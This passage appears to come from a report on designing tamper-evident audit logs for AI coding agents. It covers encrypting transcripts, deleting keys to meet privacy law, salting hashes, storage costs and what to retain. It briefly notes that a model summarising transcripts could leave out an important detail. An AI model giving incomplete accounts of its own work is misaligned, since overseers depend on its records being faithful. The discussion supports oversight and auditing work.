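A full transcript can contain anything the agent read, including passwords and customers' medical details. Copying all of it into a permanent archive gives attackers a new target. It can also conflict with a legal duty to delete personal data, because deleting an entry breaks the hash chain.

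The solution is to encrypt the content and store it separately, so that the chain contains only its hash and basic details such as the time and the tool. When the retention period ends, the company deletes the content and the key, and the chain remains valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that works this way. The company has to delete every copy of the key and any master key that could recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that whether this satisfies European privacy law depends on the circumstances.

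A hash can also reveal short, predictable data. If a log contains the hash of an eight-digit claim number, an attacker can hash all 100 million possibilities and find the match within minutes. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores that value with the encrypted content and deletes both together.

Personal data in the codebase is harder to remove. Deleting a Git revision changes the hashes of the revisions built on it, so old approvals no longer match the code. SLSA permits such deletions only for legal or privacy reasons and requires a documented process. The company should also keep a list that links the old hashes to the new ones. Replacing a leaked password is more urgent than deleting it, since someone may already have copied it.

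### What to keep

Storage is seldom the main obstacle. The log in *Agent Flight Recorder* used 512 bytes per action in tests with mostly artificial data, compared with 272 for a plain log. If the claims company merges 12,000 changes a year and each takes 200 actions, the larger log would grow by about 1.2 gigabytes a year. Transcripts of five megabytes per change would add 60 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. The outside log in *Hearsay* used 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, mostly because two agent programs rewrote their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version.

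Privacy is usually a better reason to keep less. A reasonable division for the claims company would be:

| How to keep it | What it covers |
|---|---|
| In full | Requests, approvals, policies, test results, releases, exceptions and the history of the merge gate's settings |
| In full, encrypted | Transcripts of high-risk changes, and whatever an AI reviewer received and returned when it approved a change |
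| In full until the audit ends, then in summary | Transcripts of routine changes, reduced to the commands run, the files read and the versions of the model and agent program |
| Only as a hash | Large files that the company already keeps elsewhere, such as test data and released software |
| Not at all | Passwords and access tokens, which software should remove before saving the log |

Ordinary software should produce the summaries by copying fixed fields from the transcript, since a model could leave out an important detail. If an incident or legal dispute involves a routine change, the company should keep its full transcript for longer.

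Keeping only a file's hash works when the file itself survives somewhere else. The hash can confirm that a copy matches the original, but nobody can recover the contents from the hash if every copy is gone.

The company should also test the archive before an audit. Someone who had no part in a change made eleven months ago could try to answer the questions an auditor would ask about it, without asking the engineers. They should open the encrypted files too, to check that the company still has the key.
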